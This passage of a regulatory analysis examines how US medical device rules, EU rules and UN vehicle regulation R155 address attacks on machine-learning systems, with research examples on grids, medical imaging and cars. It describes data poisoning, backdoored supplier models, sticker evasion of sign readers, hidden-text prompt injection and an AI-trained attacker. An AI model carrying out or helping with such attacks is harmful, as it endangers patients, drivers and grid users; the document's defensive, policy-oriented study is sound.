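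Forecasting models may be easier for attackers to reach, because some of their inputs come from outside the utility. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates an operator that uses a learned demand forecast to restore power after a blackout, and an attacker who tampers with the weather data behind that forecast. The restoration plan failed in three of four small sections of a 123-node network. In the worst case, changing four weather entries left 81% of a section's demand without power, while eight changes in another section left about 1% without power.

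The worst case may partly reflect how little spare capacity the simulated section had. In one run, the plan failed because it allowed for 2,822 kilowatts of demand and actual demand was 2,844, a difference of less than 1%. Even without an attack, a forecast could easily be wrong by that much. The experiment still shows when small errors matter, but an operator that kept more generation in reserve would be protected against both manipulated weather data and ordinary forecast errors.

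Elsewhere the damage is mostly financial. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, studied factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. They attacked the price forecasts with full knowledge of the forecasting model. When the changes were small enough to be hard to notice, the factories kept about 90% of the savings from flexible production. A risk assessor could accept that loss even if the attack were easy.

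Learned controllers could do more harm, and their robustness depends heavily on the attacker. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested an AI agent that recommends how to relieve overloaded power lines, averaging results over 35 simulated runs on a 14-node grid. Random errors in the data did little damage unless they were very frequent. An attack that estimated the model's most sensitive inputs at every step also did little damage, and the agent kept the grid running for more than 90% of the normal time. But when the researchers trained a second AI agent to choose the timing and type of each attack, performance fell below 30% of normal. The trained attacker could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, which a simple data check might catch. The simulation also left out the human dispatcher who, in the intended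 use, decides whether to accept each recommendation.

There is less evidence on attacks against models that diagnose faults. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025) tested such models on simulated data with missing sensors and interrupted communications. The models still identified the type of fault reliably but located it less accurately, especially without measurements of current. The study tested accidental failures, whereas a deliberate attacker would choose the most damaging ones. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) calls for more research on adversarial robustness in this area.

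Utilities may struggle to judge for themselves how practical an attack is. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, explain that smaller utilities often buy AI tools from vendors and lack the bargaining power to ask for changes. Such a utility may not know how the vendor trained a model, and it would need that information to rate an attack's feasibility. For actions with serious consequences, such as automatically disconnecting equipment to protect it, the report suggests fallback systems and manual control, which limit the harm whatever the feasibility rating.

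### Real incidents and outdated ratings

Researchers carried out all of these attacks as tests. Real attacks hit Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, and Hoque and colleagues cite them as proof that a purely digital intrusion can cause large outages. But the intruders broke into control systems and did not need to fool a learned model. These intrusions make it more plausible that a hostile state would attack a grid, but they do not show that it would target the grid's AI.

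An absence of recorded attacks would be only weak evidence of safety. A car that misses a stop sign because of stickers makes the same mistake as one that misses it in low sun, so investigators may never look for an attack. A poisoned model's wrong answer can also pass for an ordinary error.

A company that rates an attack as infeasible also has to consider whether the rating will last. Attacks are getting simpler in some respects, as the replacement of lasers with mirrors shows, and they may also need less access. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HKD-ACPA*, note that most published attacks on grid models assume full access or repeated queries, which limits their practical use. In simulation, their own attack needed neither. The trained attacker in the experiment by Tjhay and colleagues is perhaps the clearest warning. An assessor who had tried only the two weaker attacks would have rated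 the controller as robust, and that rating would have been badly wrong once someone used AI to plan the attack.

Defences can improve as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro withstood misleading text much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, although it still lost much of its accuracy. Cheaper tools also don't remove every obstacle. An attacker with software that designs better false readings still needs access to a substation's meters, and a better sticker still has to work on a car whose software the attacker has never seen. More capable AI could help attackers find ways into networks or build closer copies of the target model, but the experiments above did not test that.

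How long a low rating stays valid depends on the reason for it. A rating based on closed access, such as signed weather data or an authenticated video link, should hold for as long as those controls do. A rating based on the failure of known attacks can expire when someone publishes a better attack or the manufacturer retrains the model. The commercial car tests support a low rating for the particular hiding attacks that failed on three of the cars, but not for the car that missed the stop sign every time or for false signs on any of the four.

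## What medical device rules require

A company that rates an attack on its medical device as impractical has to defend that rating before it can sell the device. In the United States, an FDA reviewer assesses the rating under one cybersecurity statute, section 524B, and several advisory documents. The statute doesn't mention AI, and the FDA's cybersecurity guidance of February 2026 mentions it once. The detailed lists of attacks on AI models are in a draft the FDA has not finalized and an industry report that companies don't have to follow.

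### Section 524B

Section 524B covers only cyber devices, so its reach depends largely on which devices count as able to connect to the internet. The FDA includes those that can connect "whether intentionally or unintentionally, through any means". Wi-Fi and Bluetooth count, and so do the magnetic coils that doctors use to program implants. An Ethernet, serial or USB port is also enough, even if technicians use it only briefly for servicing. The FDA reasons that a device that can go online may end up online, whatever its maker intended, and cites WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that reached medical devices in hospitals.

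Hogan Lovells reports that clients were surprised by security questions about products that do not connect to the internet, and its example is a product with a single USB port. Under the FDA's reading, that product can connect, so reviewers who ask about its security are acting within the statute. A company could argue in court that a USB port is not an internet connection, but its product would stay off the market in the meantime. Only a device with no usable port and no radio clearly falls outside section 524B. Even then, the FDA can ask about security when it reviews the device's general safety and effectiveness.

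The statute applies to anyone who submits a cyber device through the 510(k) route to market or one of four others. The submitter must provide a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after sale and a software bill of materials, which is a formal inventory of the device's software components and their dependencies. The submitter must also have processes that give a reasonable assurance that "the device and related systems are cybersecure".

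The words "related systems" could matter for data poisoning. The FDA includes the manufacturer's update servers and connections to hospital networks in the term, "among other things", but does not mention the computers on which a company trains its model. The case for including these computers is good because the company controls them and an intruder who alters a model there can affect every device that later receives the model, just as an intruder on an update server can.

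The benefit of the software inventory is less clear. The FDA wants it to list commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components, along with each one's level of support and the date that support ends. The FDA doesn't say whether to include a pretrained model from another company, but one definition it draws on counts data stored in hardware as software, which would cover a model's weights. Listing the model would show the reviewer where it came from. It would not reveal a backdoor, because an inventory mainly helps people match components with known flaws.

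Since October 2023, the FDA has been prepared to turn away submissions before any detailed review if they lack the information section 524B requires. It can also reject a device after detailed review. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, an alarm for a central nursing station lacks the encryption to resist a recently discovered threat. The reviewer may ask for more performance data, and if the data are inadequate, the FDA would probably find the alarm "not substantially equivalent" to the older device its maker chose for comparison. The maker then couldn't sell the alarm through the 510(k) route.

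A reviewer could reason in the same way about a model that a published attack can fool. The comparison with an older device might weaken that reasoning, since an older AI product may be just as easy to fool. But the FDA also considers new risks in the setting where the device will operate, which should include attacks published since the older device reached the market. The FDA's own example concerns encryption, though, and the agency gives no similar example for a model.

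### The February 2026 cybersecurity guidance

The 60-page guidance mentions AI once, where it applies the FDA's five security objectives to devices that contain AI, and never uses the terms "machine learning" or "training data". The FDA probably didn't omit them deliberately, since it issued this version under a procedure for minor revisions, partly to match its new quality regulation.

Several general passages still apply to attacks on models. The FDA recommends that companies include a threat model, an analysis of how someone could attack the device and what would stop them. The threat model should cover risks from suppliers, manufacturing, installation, maintenance and connections to other devices. A company that follows this advice has to consider whether a supplier's dataset or pretrained model might be poisoned. The company should also assume that an attacker controls the hospital network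 and can alter, drop or replay its data. This assumption covers attacks through the link between the endoscopy equipment and the model, which Zhang and colleagues thought was the most likely entry point for attacks on surgical video.

The FDA's approach to risk assessment makes it harder for a manufacturer to dismiss an attack just because nobody has recorded one. Ordinary safety engineering estimates how often a failure will happen. The FDA considers this impossible for security because past incidents are a poor guide to what an attacker will do, so it asks companies to rate exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness. A company should assume the worst case or justify a milder rating that holds for the device's whole life. The FDA also says that if a hired tester can exploit a weakness, real attackers will probably find it easier to exploit as the device ages. A manufacturer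 could still give a low rating to an attack that needs full access to the model's weights, but it would have to explain why nobody will get that access while the device is in use.

The passage on known software faults comes closest to describing an evasion attack. A company may reasonably decide to live with a fault that doctors encounter only now and then, but an attacker could search for the same fault and find a way to trigger it continuously. The FDA therefore wants companies to assess the security effects of faults they have decided not to fix. Every classifier makes some mistakes, and an evasion attack produces them on demand. A stated accuracy of 95% describes ordinary patients, and an attacker can push the error rate far above 5%. This weakens any argument by the company that the mistakes are expected errors and not faults.

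The FDA also asks for diagrams with explanations, which it calls architecture views. There are at least four types:

- a global view of the device and everything connected to it
- a view of how an attack could harm several patients at once
- a view of the path that updates take to the device
- views of each function where a security failure could affect safety or effectiveness.

The multi-patient view applies well to machine learning. The FDA's example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart together, leaving too few staff to watch the patients. If a manufacturer installs the same poisoned model in every device, all the devices will respond to the same trigger.

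The recommended security controls cover eight categories: authentication, authorisation, cryptography, integrity, confidentiality, logging of suspicious events, recovery, and updates. The device should verify that nobody has altered incoming data in transit or storage, check that the data have the expected format, and, where appropriate, check that values fall within safe limits. These controls would stop many attempts to tamper with a scan on its way to the model, but not a scan that someone altered before it was sent. The FDA acknowledges that cryptographic checks "do not verify data validity", and an altered image can still have the right format and permissible pixel values.

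It is also unclear whether the FDA's definitions cover physical attacks. The guidance defines a threat as something that works through an information system, by means such as unauthorised access or changes to information. Someone who marks a patient's skin before a photograph has arguably done neither. But the definition of cybersecurity includes preventing "misuse", and a vulnerability can be any exploitable weakness in an information system. A reviewer could therefore justify asking about marked skin, though less easily than asking about a hacked image server.

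Attacks on privacy mostly fall outside the review. The FDA generally doesn't treat the loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on safety or effectiveness, and leaves it to other laws, such as HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Membership inference doesn't change any diagnosis, so a reviewer working from this guidance would have little reason to hold up a device over it. Model extraction is different if the attacker can use the copied model to prepare an evasion attack, because that could harm patients.

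How much a company has to submit depends on the device's cybersecurity risk, which the FDA's examples tie largely to the device's connections. A simple standalone thermometer needs few controls, while one that connects to a network or helps to control a treatment needs more. A device with only a USB port needs fewer views than one that uses the cloud. This makes sense for ordinary intrusions, but it could understate the risk of evasion, because a skin cancer classifier on an isolated computer is still open to anyone who can influence the photographs. The FDA also considers the device's intended use and the potential harm to patients, so a careful reviewer could correct for this.

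The FDA's quality regulation makes ISO 13485 compulsory, and that standard requires manufacturers to have controls to ensure that suppliers meet the manufacturer's requirements. This seems to apply when a manufacturer buys a pretrained model or labelled images. But the FDA does not consider compliance with the quality regulation in 510(k) decisions, so the duty may not be properly checked until an inspector visits.

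### The draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. According to the official notice, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the draft is neither final nor "for implementation at this time". The draft's cybersecurity section covers seven threats, and the FDA intends its recommendations to help companies that make cyber devices meet their duties under section 524B. This is the agency's clearest statement that section 524B, a law on connected devices, extends to attacks on models.

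The draft lists data poisoning, model evasion, data leakage, and model inversion or stealing. It also lists overfitting, bias and performance drift, which can occur without an attacker. An overfitted model has learned its training examples too closely and does badly on new patients. A biased model is systematically wrong, often for one group of patients. Drift is a loss of performance as the data change. The draft covers attackers who cause these problems deliberately, for example by shifting a model's inputs slightly over time. Such an attack could be hard to tell from a gradual change in the hospital's patients.

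The draft's list does not include prompt injection, although the list is explicitly not exhaustive. The draft describes evasion as crafting or modifying inputs to deceive a model into an incorrect classification. This arguably covers the hidden text that made models overlook cancers in the oncology experiment. It fits prompt injection less well when the attacker wants a model to reveal data or take some action.

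The draft also suggests controls against poisoning, such as validating and cleaning data, looking for anomalies, using cryptographic hashes, and adversarial training, which means retraining the model on attacked examples. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It can therefore reveal tampering with a finished dataset, but not poisoning that happened before the company computed the hash.

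The FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns to counter evasion. It warns that adversarial training can reduce accuracy and asks companies to explain how they manage the trade-off. DIGITALEUROPE complained that European AI law might not leave room for such a balance. The FDA's draft allows for that balance but sets no minimum robustness or maximum loss of accuracy.

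Some of the other suggestions fit their purpose less well, so a company could adopt several controls from the list and still do little about the threat they are meant to address. For forged data that introduce bias or overfitting, the draft proposes watermarking the model, but by the FDA's own description a watermark proves ownership. It also proposes secure multi-party computation, which lets several hospitals train a model together without showing one another their data. This protects patients' privacy but could make poisoning harder to catch, because no one can inspect all the training examples.

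The draft's section on data management may be more useful against poisoning than some of these controls, although the FDA wrote it mainly to address bias and quality. The FDA asks where and when a company collected its data, who labelled them, how the company stores and secures them, and how it keeps test data away from the model's developers. A reviewer with this information can see how many outsiders could have tampered with the training set.

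Testing on separate data protects less well against deliberate attacks than against accidental errors. In one of the FDA's examples, rulers appear in photographs of melanoma, so a model may learn to associate rulers with cancer. Photographs from another hospital, without rulers, would expose the mistake because the model's accuracy would fall. They would probably not expose a backdoor, because they are unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger.

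Companies that submit an AI-enabled device should add the AI risks to their threat model, risk assessment and architecture views. They should also describe their access controls and encryption, how they remove patients' identities from sensitive data, and how their security testing addresses the risks to the model.

Two major trade associations considered the draft at least partly redundant with existing FDA guidance, according to *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025). That complaint is plausible for parts of the draft, but less so for the list of threats, since the cybersecurity guidance doesn't name any attack on a model.

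The FDA then left the draft unfinished for well over a year. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the draft on the B-list, which is for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The final version will at least need new references, because the draft builds on the 2023 cybersecurity guidance, which the FDA has since replaced twice. The final guidance will still be advice, but reviewers will be able to cite it as the agency's current thinking.

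### AAMI CR515

CR515, a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) on the security of machine-learning devices, goes further than the FDA's draft. According to Hogan Lovells, its 15 types of threat include poisoning, evasion, model inversion and membership inference. The report also covers manipulation of a model's outputs and attacks through compromised machine-learning libraries or other third-party components. A company that checks only its inputs and training data could miss an intruder who changes the model's output before it reaches the doctor's screen.

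The FDA has included CR515 in its recognised consensus standards since 19 February 2026. Manufacturers can cite it in submissions but don't have to. Even so, in Arnett's interview for the trade magazine *24×7*, quality and compliance adviser Eric Henry says he expects that companies will have to show they have incorporated its considerations. He has seen the FDA cite recognised standards, or copy text from them, in letters about deficient submissions and in factory inspection findings.

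This is the most direct evidence that optional documents influence what the FDA demands, but it is one consultant's experience with recognised standards in general. Henry gives no example of a deficiency letter that cites CR515, which had only just been recognised.

CR515 is also a consensus report rather than a full standard. AAMI uses this format for urgent topics because experts can produce it quickly, with less demanding review and approval than a standard. Henry values CR515's list of considerations but told Arnett that it doesn't make clear how they fit into the established process for designing medical software. Two companies could therefore do quite different work and both say they had followed CR515. AAMI has no immediate plans to turn it into a standard.

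CR515 is easier to apply together with SW96, AAMI's standard for managing security risks in devices. FDA already cites SW96 as a model for the risk management report in a submission. CR515 identifies threats specific to machine learning to consider in the risk management process, so a company that follows SW96 would have little reason to leave them out.

Hospitals may also use the report. Henry suggests asking vendors which threats they modelled, what they assumed about input data, and what happens if the model behaves differently after an update. A hospital can refuse to buy a device if it doesn't like the answers. The risk of losing a sale gives manufacturers a commercial reason to prepare answers, but it is not a legal sanction, and it depends on the hospital having someone who can judge them.

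### Generative AI devices

The experimental evidence of attacks on medical models is strongest for generative AI, where the FDA's advice is least developed. On 18 August 2026, the agency issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026), which asks for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale and other topics. The paper covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The law firm stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the FDA will expect in submissions. The paper therefore creates no duty to resist prompt injection or any other attack.

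The paper's framework for rating risk also seems to focus on errors, whatever their cause. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the framework has two dimensions: what the software does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and what could happen if someone relies on an incorrect output. Neither measures how easily an attacker could cause the error. Two models that read the same scans for the same purpose would get the same rating even if hidden text fooled one of them far more often. The framework could still help indirectly if it brings more scrutiny to devices where a successful attack would do the most harm.

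The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, a report on the responses. In August, Covington thought formal guidance could be several steps away. Taylor reports that the FDA has since made draft guidance one of its top priorities for fiscal 2027. Until that draft appears, a company with a generative AI device has to work from section 524B, the general cybersecurity guidance and a draft AI guidance that doesn't name prompt injection.

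### The European rules

Annex I to the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sets out the basic security duties. Under section 17.2, manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account risk management, "including information security". Section 17.4 requires them to specify the minimum hardware, network and security measures the software needs. Under section 18.8, devices must be protected, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them from working as intended. Unlike section 524B, these clauses apply whether or not the device can connect to the internet.

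The clause on unauthorised access covers an intruder who replaces a model or alters a scan on a server, but it doesn't obviously cover an altered object in front of a camera. For that, a regulator would have to rely on more general duties, such as the requirement in Section 17.1 that programmable devices be reliable and perform in line with their intended use. Because the rules refer to the "state of the art", their requirements can also grow without an amendment. As defences against evasion become normal practice, it gets harder for a company to justify leaving them out. At present, those defences have a poor record, so it is difficult to say what the state of the art requires beyond testing and sensible precautions.

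The official guidance on these clauses is MDCG 2019-16, endorsed in December 2019 by the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of experts from the member states. Like the FDA's guidance, it is not legally binding. It recommends that manufacturers manage security risks alongside safety risks, build several layers of defence, test their security measures and tell hospitals what protection the device needs its surroundings to provide. Its method comes from conventional IT security. A manufacturer can apply it to a poisoned dataset, but has to look elsewhere for information on threats specific to machine learning.

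A notified body checks the evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices, including most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Without its certificate, the manufacturer can't sell the device, and national authorities can order a dangerous product off the market. The European rules therefore have real sanctions. Their main weakness as robustness law is that they give notified bodies few specific requirements to hold a company to. The AI Act was meant to supply much of that detail.

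### Which attacks the US rules reach

US device law clearly meets the last of the three conditions for a de facto robustness law, that failure has a consequence. Besides the sanctions tied to section 524B, poor security information in a device's labelling can make the product "misbranded", which is a separate violation. Whether the law meets the other two conditions, that the text covers the attack and that someone checks the evidence, depends on the attack. The last column of the table uses Hogan Lovells' examples of reviewers' questions, which are not a complete list.

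| Attack | Statute and regulation | Advice | Reviewers' reported questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning and backdoors | General duty in section 524B; supplier controls in the quality regulation | Supply-chain risks in the 2026 guidance; named in the AI draft and CR515 | Data poisoning; data management and control |
| Evasion through a network or server | General duty in section 524B | Hostile networks and data integrity in the 2026 guidance; evasion named in the AI draft and CR515 | None among the examples |
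| Evasion through a physical object | Arguable under section 524B; general duty of safety and effectiveness | Doubtful under the 2026 guidance; evasion named in the AI draft and CR515 | None among the examples |
| Model inversion and membership inference | Little, unless patients could come to harm | Inversion named in the AI draft, both in CR515 | Access to personal data |
| Prompt injection | General duty in section 524B | Not named in the 2026 guidance or the AI draft | None among the examples |

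Data poisoning has the strongest case for meeting all three conditions. The statute is broad enough, the advice is specific, reviewers reportedly ask about it, and the FDA can refuse a company that has no good answer. But the evidence reviewers receive will often show how the company protects its data rather than how the trained model behaves. That evidence is enough to address the risk of an intruder on a training server, but not the risk that a dataset was poisoned before the company bought it.

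Evasion through a hospital network probably qualifies too, because altering data in transit is an ordinary security failure as well as an attack on a model. The case for including physical evasion rests on a generous reading of the statute and on advice that is still a draft or optional. Neither the lawyers nor Henry mentions a device that the FDA refused because someone could fool its model, so it is uncertain how strictly reviewers would treat this weakness.

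The FDA could settle much of this without new legislation. Section 524B allows it to add cybersecurity requirements by regulation but doesn't oblige it to. The FDA can also attach binding conditions, known as special controls, when it authorises a new type of device through the De Novo route, which is for products with no suitable older device for comparison. The FDA mentions this option for plans to monitor an AI device's performance. It could also use special controls to require evidence that a new type of diagnostic model withstands particular attacks. Later devices of that type would have to meet the same condition.

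## What vehicle security rules require

While a medical device maker has to persuade a reviewer that a particular product is secure, a carmaker in Europe or Japan has to pass two checks, one on the company and one on each type of vehicle. The carmaker does most of the risk assessment itself. Both checks come from UN Regulation No. 155 (R155), a general cybersecurity rule that doesn't mention AI. The UN adopted separate rules for automated driving in June 2026, but they are mainly about safety, and its guidance on AI in vehicles is still a draft.

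### The company certificate and the vehicle approval

The consolidated text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that runs a function such as braking. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS), the processes and responsibilities through which it handles cyber risks. It must show an approval authority that these processes cover development, production and the period after production ends, until the vehicles are no longer on the road. The processes must identify, rate and treat risks, test security, keep the risk assessment current, and detect and respond to attacks. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority must withdraw it if the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements.

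A company could get this certificate without anyone examining a model. The company's processes affect whether someone will ask whether a dataset has been poisoned, but the certificate doesn't show what they found.

The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type. It must identify the vehicle's critical elements and carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of those elements and their interactions with one another and with external systems. In the assessment, the manufacturer must consider every threat listed in Part A of Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk". It must use "proportionate" mitigations to protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies, and test those mitigations before approval.

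The authority, or a technical service working for it, checks the documents and tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer left out an Annex 5 threat, didn't protect the vehicle against a risk it had identified, or did too little testing, or if the authority hasn't received enough information to judge. These rules formally give the authority less discretion than an FDA reviewer has, but it keeps much of that discretion in practice because it has to decide what counts as exhaustive, proportionate or enough.

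R155 has a procedure for keeping those decisions consistent. Before an authority grants its first approval, it must upload its assessment methods and minimum performance levels to a UN database, where other authorities can comment within 14 days. If they can't resolve a disagreement, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation that all of them must follow. An authority could use this procedure to ask how the others assess a model that reads road signs. But R155 doesn't require authorities to have a criterion for assessing such models, and the United Kingdom and Germany said in 2025 that authorities had no frame of reference for auditing AI development.

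### The threats in Annex 5

Part A of Annex 5 lists threats with examples, and Parts B and C match them with mitigations. The manufacturer must use a listed mitigation if it is relevant to an identified risk, and must find another if the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. None of the entries mentions machine learning, so the third column below is an interpretation.

| Entry | Threat | Attack on a model it could cover | Listed mitigation |
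| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.1 | Spoofed messages | Evasion through false messages from other vehicles or false positioning signals | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages |
| 12.3 | Software manipulated before the update process | A backdoored model in an otherwise genuine update | Secure update procedures |
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | A laser aimed at a lidar sensor | Security controls on systems with remote access |
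| 19.1 | Extraction of proprietary software | Copying a model from the vehicle | Access controls |
| 20.4 | Falsified driving data, such as speed or direction | Corrupted inputs, or poisoned data if the company trains on data from its cars | Access controls; comparing data from different sources |
| 25.1 | Falsified parameters of key functions | Changes to a model's weights | Access controls |
| 27.1 | Hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | A backdoored model from a supplier | Best practices for secure development |
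| 32.1 | Physical manipulation, including of the information a sensor collects | Evasion through a tampered sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

Changes to a model's weights are probably the easiest case. The examples in entry 25.1 are brake data and the airbag deployment threshold. The weights of a model that controls steering are parameters in much the same sense, and someone who alters them has broken into the vehicle or its update system. Access controls are a sensible defence for all three.

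In June 2023 the UN vehicle forum adopted a supplement to R155 "to improve explanations and examples for spoofing threats", according to *UN R155* (2023), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. All 35 parties present for the vote supported the supplement, which took effect in January 2024. The examples in the current text of entry 4.1 are messages that vehicles exchange about their position and manoeuvres, and satellite positioning messages. This helps if a driving model uses such messages as input, because the car can check who sent them. The entry doesn't mention camera images, which have no sender to check.

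Entry 16.3 mentions sensors, and pointing a hostile laser at a lidar unit is clearly interference. However, the listed mitigation is to secure systems that have remote access, which doesn't protect against the laser, so the manufacturer has to find its own mitigation. Elsewhere, Annex 5 makes a suggestion that suits models better. It recommends comparing different sources of information to deal with manipulated sensor data. For example, a digital map that shows a stop sign at a junction would contradict a camera that doesn't detect one.

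The rules cover data poisoning during development less clearly. Annex 5 covers back-end servers "related to vehicles in the field", which describes an update server better than the computers on which a company trains its models. Entry 27.1 describes a backdoored model from a supplier quite well, but the only mitigation it lists is to follow best practices. Since buyers have trouble finding backdoors even with full access to a model's weights, it isn't clear what practice an authority could demand.

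### The sticker on the road sign

Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign doesn't touch the car or any system connected to it. The text of R155 supports arguments both for and against covering this attack.

The rules arguably cover the sticker because they define a threat as "a potential cause of an unwanted incident", which is broad enough to include it. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, and they can hardly claim not to know about this one, since ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses the fooling of a sign-recognition system to illustrate its attack scenarios for autonomous driving. Entry 32.1 also supports coverage, because its example is a magnet that tampers with a sensor connected to the gearbox. The magnet gives the sensor false information without changing the car's software, which is roughly what the sticker does to the camera.

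However, R155 defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a sign isn't obviously such a threat. The magnet acts on the car's own sensor, while the sticker changes an object that the sensor observes correctly. Entry 16.3 appears under threats to a vehicle's connectivity, and most of the listed mitigations protect access or check authenticity.

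The rules are probably best read as requiring a manufacturer to consider the sticker in its risk assessment, which takes little effort. An authority would probably have difficulty refusing approval over the sticker alone, because the manufacturer could rely on the definition of cyber security to challenge the refusal. No authority or court appears to have decided the question.

The resulting boundary is odd from an engineer's point of view. The rules cover a laser that interferes with lidar, but it is arguable whether they cover a mirror that misleads it and doubtful that they cover a sticker that fools a camera, although all three could cause the same crash. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, a paper by Woitschek with co-authors from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, argues that regulations such as R155 don't take AI-specific issues into account.

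### How the risk rating decides whether a control is needed

R155 doesn't prescribe a method for the risk assessment. Manufacturers commonly use the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard. R155 mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements and the standard's can be closely matched.

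In a TARA, the assessor identifies what needs protection, such as the output of a sign reader, and describes how an attack on it could cause harm. The assessor then rates the impact on safety, money, privacy and the vehicle's operation as severe, major, moderate or negligible. A severe safety impact means that someone could suffer life-threatening or fatal injuries.

The other rating, feasibility, can be high, medium, low or very low. A common method scores an attack on the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment it requires. More points mean a harder attack. In the standard's example scheme, up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The assessor combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. The company can then avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example, through insurance) or accept it.

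Suppose a car with automated driving relies on its camera to detect stop signs, and an attacker uses stickers to make the car drive through a junction. Someone could die, so the impact is severe. The attack's feasibility depends on what the assessor thinks the attacker would need. The table uses the standard's example points for three assumptions, but the points chosen for each are illustrative.

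| | Attacker needs confidential details of the model | Attacker designs stickers on a public model | Attacker copies a published design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
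| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 31 | 24 | 5 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Low | High |
| Risk value in the standard's example matrix | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The standard doesn't set the level of risk a company may accept. If this company accepts risk values of 1 and 2, it can record its reasons for thinking an attacker needs confidential details and leave the car as it is. If it thinks public information is enough for an attack, it needs a control, such as checking the camera against a map. R155 then requires the company to implement and test the control.

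The experiments by Wang and colleagues on commercial cars show how hard this choice can be. The high feasibility rating is right for the car that missed a stop sign every time. The other three cars resisted every attack, and the points scheme has no entry for an attack that is easy to try but rarely works. An assessor could add points for the time needed to develop a working version. That would be reasonable if the manufacturer had tried the attack on its own car, but otherwise the extra points would be a guess.

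The standard also allows a simpler method, which rates feasibility by the attacker's route. An attack over a network gets a high rating, and one that needs physical access gets a very low rating. The very low rating makes sense for an attacker who has to open the car to reach its wiring. The person with the stickers needs no access to the car, so the attack doesn't fit any of the categories. An assessor who classified it as physical would get a risk value of 2, and the company in this example would do nothing, however easy the stickers were to make.

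The impact rating can change the result just as much. If the sign reader only displays a symbol to a driver who is watching the road, the assessor may rate the impact as negligible. The risk value is then 1, even for an attack that anyone could carry out. That rating may be right for a dashboard display, but it would be wrong if the company later let the same sign reader control the car's speed.

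A low rating also makes the authority less likely to find a mistake. R155 requires authorities to focus their sample tests on, but not limit them to, risks that the manufacturer rated as high. An attack that the manufacturer wrongly rates as impractical may therefore be neither controlled nor tested. A rating can also become wrong later. In the example, a published design reduces the attacker's score from 24 to 5 without any change to the car. The company's CSMS must include a process for keeping the assessment current, but someone there has to notice the publication and recognise that it matters.

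### Models from suppliers

Carmakers often buy a camera together with the software that interprets its images. R155 requires the carmaker to identify and manage supplier-related risks. The carmaker must collect and verify information through the supply chain, and the authority checks the resulting documents. Even if a supplier claims that the information is a trade secret, the supplier or the carmaker must give the authority enough information, in confidence, to carry out its checks.

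The NIS Cooperation Group, in which EU governments coordinate cybersecurity policy, concluded in 2026 that type approval does not sufficiently mitigate supplier-level threats. The structure of R155 makes this plausible. The certificate covers the vehicle manufacturer's processes, and the authority mostly sees a supplier through the manufacturer's paperwork, which could look normal even if the supplier is hostile or has been hacked without knowing it.

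Direct approval of components might help. In April 2026 the United Kingdom presented an initial concept for approving electronic components and separate technical units under R155, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The makers of these parts would need their own CSMS. A subgroup is developing the idea, but such approval may not cover a camera that the carmaker installs in the factory. Japan has asked whether the definition of a separate technical unit includes control units already part of the base vehicle's electronics.

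### The new rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN vehicle forum adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). These systems do all the driving under specified conditions, and some can ask a person to take over. R185 applies to passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and to light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It does not cover ordinary driver assistance.

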